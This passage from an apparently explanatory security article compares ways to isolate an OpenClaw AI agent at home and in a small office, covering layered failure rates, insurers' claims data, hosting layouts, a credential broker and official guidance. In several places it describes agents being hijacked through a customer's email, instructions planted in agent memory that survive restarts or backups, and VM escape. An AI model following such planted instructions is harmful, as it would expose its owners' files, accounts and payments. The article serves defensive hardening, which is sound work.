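| One half | 2.56% | 2.50% |

When a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, adding a third layer with the same weakness lowers the risk only from 1.16% to 1.01%. Keeping two layers and halving the shared fraction lowers it to 0.70%.

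One common shared cause is an administrator password used for both the desktop and the router. An intruder who learns it on the desktop could use it to delete the VLAN rules, perhaps from another device that can open the router's settings page. Using a different password for the router removes this shared cause and is free.

In many homes, a single router runs the VLANs, the firewall and the guest Wi-Fi, so one flaw in its software could defeat all three. Most households wouldn't buy a second router for this reason, but they can install the router's updates promptly and add a firewall on the file server itself.

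The host computer can also be a shared cause of failure if it runs the VM, the VM's firewall rule and the credential broker. The owner can add the second firewall rule described earlier on the router, and can also move the broker to another machine.

Layers can fail together even without a shared flaw, because some intruders are much more capable than others. Suppose one intruder in ten is skilled and defeats each layer half the time, while the others never succeed. Each layer then fails against 5% of all intruders. Both layers fail against a quarter of the skilled ones, or 2.5% of all intruders, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if the failures were independent. An owner who multiplies the failure rates of separate products can therefore underestimate the risk that they all fail.

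### What insurers' claims show

Insurers know which customers suffered losses and often what defences those customers said they had, so their records could show whether segmentation reduces losses. The studies so far are inconclusive.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and incident notices, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each security measure, the insurance broker calculated a "signal strength":

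signal strength = P(claim without the measure) / P(claim with the measure)

A value of 2 means companies without the measure were twice as likely to report an incident. Software that automatically enforces secure settings scored highest, at 5.58. Managing administrator rights on employees' computers came second, at 2.92. None of the ten highest-scoring questions was about dividing the network.

In this study, Marsh McLennan considered only types of measure that it expected to make incidents less frequent, not those that make them less costly. Segmentation mainly limits what an intruder can do after getting in, so much of its benefit would not appear in the results. They are therefore not evidence that segmentation fails.

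The highest score, 5.58 for automatic settings software, is also less certain than it looks because about 96% of companies already had the software, leaving only 4% for comparison. Requiring a second login step for administrators scored 0.85. Taken literally, companies with the extra step had more claims, which probably reflects other differences between the companies.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, discusses this problem of *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both the defence and the outcome. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor login does not help a company restore its files, so it is more likely that well-run companies use it and are also better prepared to recover.

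An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose segmentation has no effect on claims, but well-run companies are more likely to use it:

| Companies | With segmentation | Without segmentation | Chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 well run | 900 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 badly run | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The 1,000 companies with segmentation make 18 + 10 = 28 claims, and the 1,000 without it make 2 + 90 = 92. The signal strength is 92/28, or about 3.3, even though segmentation has no effect in this example. A study could avoid this error by comparing companies that are similar in other respects.

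Segmentation is especially hard for insurers to study. The review explains that many researchers scan companies from the internet, which reveals only outward-facing systems and can't show whether a desktop can reach a file server. Questionnaires can cover the internal network, but the answers are self-reported. The review also finds that how a company sets up a measure matters more than whether it has one. For example, the owner of a VLAN with no blocking rule could truthfully answer that the network is segmented.

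Marsh updated its study in 2025. The summary in Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) covers incident planning, monitoring, multi-factor login, training and patching, but not segmentation. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges key cybersecurity control reducing cyber risk* reports that each 25% increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. This is also a correlation, and companies that install the software everywhere may be more careful in other ways.

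One claims study, Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025), states that wide use of zero trust could have reduced insured losses by up to 31%. Zscaler, which sells zero-trust products, commissioned Marsh McLennan to search descriptions of incidents from 2017 to 2023 for keywords that suggested whether zero trust would be expected to stop the attack.

The 31% is the upper end of a range, and the white paper does not publish the lower end. Another 23% of incidents were a kind that zero trust would not have stopped, and the remaining 46% had too little detail to classify. The researchers did not compare companies that used zero trust with companies that did not, so the result is a judgment about which attacks zero trust should stop. Zscaler also applies the share of incidents to the money lost, which assumes that the preventable incidents cost as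 much on average as the others.

The share was negligible for companies with revenue below $50 million, the group closest to a small office. In the white paper, the highest share was 60%, for companies with revenue above $100 billion. Zscaler's press release, *Zero Trust Security Reduces Cyber Insurance Claims* (2025), gives the same 60% for companies with revenue above $1 billion.

Agents have led to few insurance claims so far. The insurer Resilience recorded no losses from prompt injection or misuse of agents among its customers in the first half of 2026, according to its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), but it expects losses from agents to follow. Deceiving people, for example with a fake message or a cloned voice, accounted for 85.3% of losses. Resilience's customers have an average revenue of about $2 billion, so its data do not cover households. Resilience recommends segmentation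 and zero trust, citing CrowdStrike's breakout times. In Zscaler's white paper, a Resilience executive says that the two companies' shared clients have fewer losses, but gives no figures.

Smaller firms also lose money mainly through email. In Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report*, which covers more than 100,000 policyholders, email account compromise and payment fraud made up 58% of claims. Neither a VM nor a VLAN stops an intruder from misusing an email account that the agent can open. A firm that lets an agent handle payment requests should have a person confirm any change of bank details by calling a number the firm already has.

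### Four layouts for a home

The homeowner could run the agent in four places. The table compares them for the home with 12 devices, in the case where the intruder controls the agent. The third layout uses the VLAN rules given earlier, with the file server collecting finished documents from the desktop.

| Layout | Extra cost | Upkeep | Local devices the agent can contact | Main remaining exposure |
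|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the everyday laptop | None | Usual updates | 11 of 11 | The owner's files and logins |
| In a VM on that laptop | Memory and disk space | A second operating system and the VM program | 11 of 11 | Secrets and folders shared with the VM, or the whole laptop after an escape |
| On a spare computer with its own network and accounts | Electricity, and perhaps a new router | A second computer, firewall rules and extra accounts | 0 of 11 | The agent's own files and accounts |
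| On a rented cloud server | A regular fee | The server, its firewall and the provider account | 0 of 12 | Uploaded files, the agent's accounts and the provider account |

The everyday laptop is the cheapest choice but also the worst. An intruder could use the owner's open browser sessions, read the family's files and try to get into every device in the house. Cleaning up would also be disruptive, because the owner would have to erase the computer the family uses every day. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) calls OpenClaw "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation".

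A VM on the same laptop closes one path and opens few new ones, so it is almost always an improvement. It does little to protect other devices on the home network until the owner adds a firewall rule that blocks local addresses. It suits an owner who has no second computer and runs the agent for short tasks, but it is less suited to continuous work because the agent stops whenever the laptop sleeps.

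A spare computer on its own network protects both the laptop and the other devices. If the owner already has the computer and a suitable router, the main running cost is electricity. A desktop that draws 50 watts all year uses 438 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $88 at an example price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A small computer that draws 10 watts would use a fifth as much electricity.

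The protection depends on the separate accounts as much as on the separate machine. TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* rates the isolation of a small dedicated computer as "medium" and that of a VM or Docker container as "high", because the computer "runs on a real machine with real credentials". This is true of a former family computer with saved logins, but not of one that the owner has erased and given its own accounts. The article also gives containers the same rating as VMs, even though containers share the host's kernel.

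An agent on a rented server is outside the home network, so it cannot contact the camera or the file server unless the owner connects them, for example through a mesh VPN. The owner also doesn't need VLAN rules at home to isolate the agent. But any documents the agent works on must leave the house, and the server has a public address. Many of the exposed OpenClaw gateways counted in March were on cloud servers. The owner should block all incoming connections except an encrypted login and remove any cloud permissions the server does not need.

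The provider account is also a new target, because whoever controls it may be able to copy the server's disk. The owner should protect the account with a second login step and never store its password on the server.

Some cloud services delete the agent's machine after each task. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes Moltworker, a Cloudflare design that runs OpenClaw in a small, temporary VM. Malware in the VM is deleted with it, but the design keeps data in separate storage between restarts. If that data includes the agent's memory, an instruction an attacker planted there could survive.

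The spare computer, with its own accounts and working firewall rules, protects the family's files and other devices better than the VM on the laptop does, but it is no better at stopping data from leaving by an approved route. It costs little if the family already owns one. The spare computer keeps documents at home, while the cloud server removes the risk that a mistake in the router's rules exposes the family's devices. An owner whose agent only writes code for public projects might reasonably prefer the cloud. For private documents, the spare computer is the better choice, ideally with the agent in a VM on it.

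### A small office with an agent zone

Consider a firm with eight employees and two agents. One agent reads customers' email and the other summarises invoices. The firm creates a separate network, the agent zone, with one computer that runs each agent in its own VM. A credential broker and an outbound proxy run on a different computer outside the zone. The firm allows only these connections:

| From | To | Purpose |
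|---|---|---|
| Staff computers | Agent zone | Giving tasks and collecting results |
| Agents | Credential broker | Requests to the database, file server and email account |
| Agents | Outbound proxy | Approved websites |
| Broker | Database, file server and email service | Requests that the rules allow |
| Broker, proxy and VM host | Log store | Adding records, but not changing or deleting them |

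The agents cannot contact each other, the staff computers or the database directly. The firm has to use the VM host to block traffic between the agents, because traffic between two VMs on one computer may never reach the office firewall.

If an intruder hijacks the email agent through a customer's email, they can read and perhaps send email within the broker's limits, but they cannot request invoices, because the broker gives that permission only to the other agent. If the intruder escapes from the VM to the host, both agents' permissions are at risk, but the broker's stored passwords are on another computer, which should have a different administrator password. If the intruder takes over the broker, the database, file server and email account are exposed, so the firm should update the broker first and give it as few permissions as possible.

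UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a real arrangement with some of these features. Employees at UiPath, an automation company, can start an OpenClaw VM with one command. OpenClaw runs under a separate user account with reduced privileges, and a proxy filters requests to it. A program in the VM continuously copies the logs to cloud storage.

Copying the logs promptly preserves a record of what happened before an intrusion. An intruder with administrator rights in the VM could still falsify later entries, so the firm also needs records from the broker and proxy. UiPath's log program uses the identity of the employee who started the VM. A firm that adopts this design should check what else that identity gives access to, and whether it lets someone delete old logs.

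The office design needs a second computer and someone to maintain the rules. Practitioners in Dube's survey tended to agree that their projects had failed partly because the rules required manual work, they knew too little about what was on the network, and they had difficulty identifying legitimate connections. Projects that included the general office network were more likely to have the widest range of problems. These findings favour starting with a zone for the agents and leaving the rest of the office network unchanged, since a new zone has few existing connections to break.

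The firm can calculate how much the zone must reduce risk to justify its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the zone costs $3,000 a year in equipment and working time, and that a serious intrusion would cost $60,000. The zone is then worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of such an intrusion by at least five percentage points. No insurer's study gives the actual reduction, so the firm has to judge whether five points is plausible. The case for the zone is stronger if the agent can change the firm's only copy of its accounts than if it drafts advertisements.

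### Official and makers' guidance

Guidance from 2026 largely matches these layouts. Microsoft advises anyone who tests OpenClaw to use a dedicated VM or a separate computer, with accounts created only for the agent, limited outbound access and no sensitive data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including CISA and NSA, recommend segmentation, separate domains for high-risk agents, overlapping controls and denying agents write access to logs.

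OpenClaw's makers do not promise complete protection either. SkyPilot, whose software runs programs on rented machines, quotes their documentation as saying, "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup."

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. Microsoft adds that in most environments the right decision may be not to deploy OpenClaw at all. By either standard, the homeowner's agent should not file tax records, even from a well-isolated desktop. None of the four layouts removes the risk of giving it that job, because the agent has to read the records to file them.

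Microsoft's later advice includes lighter forms of isolation. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) announces a preview of process isolation for agents that run in the user's own Windows environment. Microsoft intends owners to match the type of isolation to the risk of the work. A process sandbox may be enough for a short calculation on harmless data, but because it shares the laptop's kernel, it is a weak substitute for a separate machine when an agent reads strangers' messages all day.

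Microsoft also tells owners to treat the agent's machine as disposable and rebuild it regularly. OpenClaw's working folder can be backed up without its credentials, while a backup of the full OpenClaw folder includes tokens a thief could use. Restoring the latest backup can bring back an instruction an attacker planted in the agent's memory. The owner should keep several dated copies, restore one from before the intrusion and replace every token.

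The evidence for this guidance is weaker than the agreement among its sources suggests. Microsoft's example of a malicious skill is plausible, but it doesn't measure how isolated computers compare with ordinary ones, and Microsoft's table of controls recommends the company's own products. The six agencies acknowledge that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Their advice rests mainly on established security principles, and their agreement is not equivalent to several independent tests of the same design.

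Because of this uncertainty, the agencies recommend that organisations start with limited access and expand it gradually. The homeowner could let the agent handle only copies of unimportant documents for a month, then give it access to one real folder. A month without problems would show that the agent can do the work without frequent mistakes, but not that it could resist an attacker.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added in July that organisations may need a way to interrupt or halt an agent. The homeowner can stop an agent on the spare desktop by unplugging the computer. An agent on a rented server keeps running until someone stops it from the provider's control panel, so the owner should keep the login for that panel on a phone or laptop that the agent cannot reach. In either case, the owner has to revoke the agent's tokens, because an intruder who has copied them can keep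 using them from another computer.
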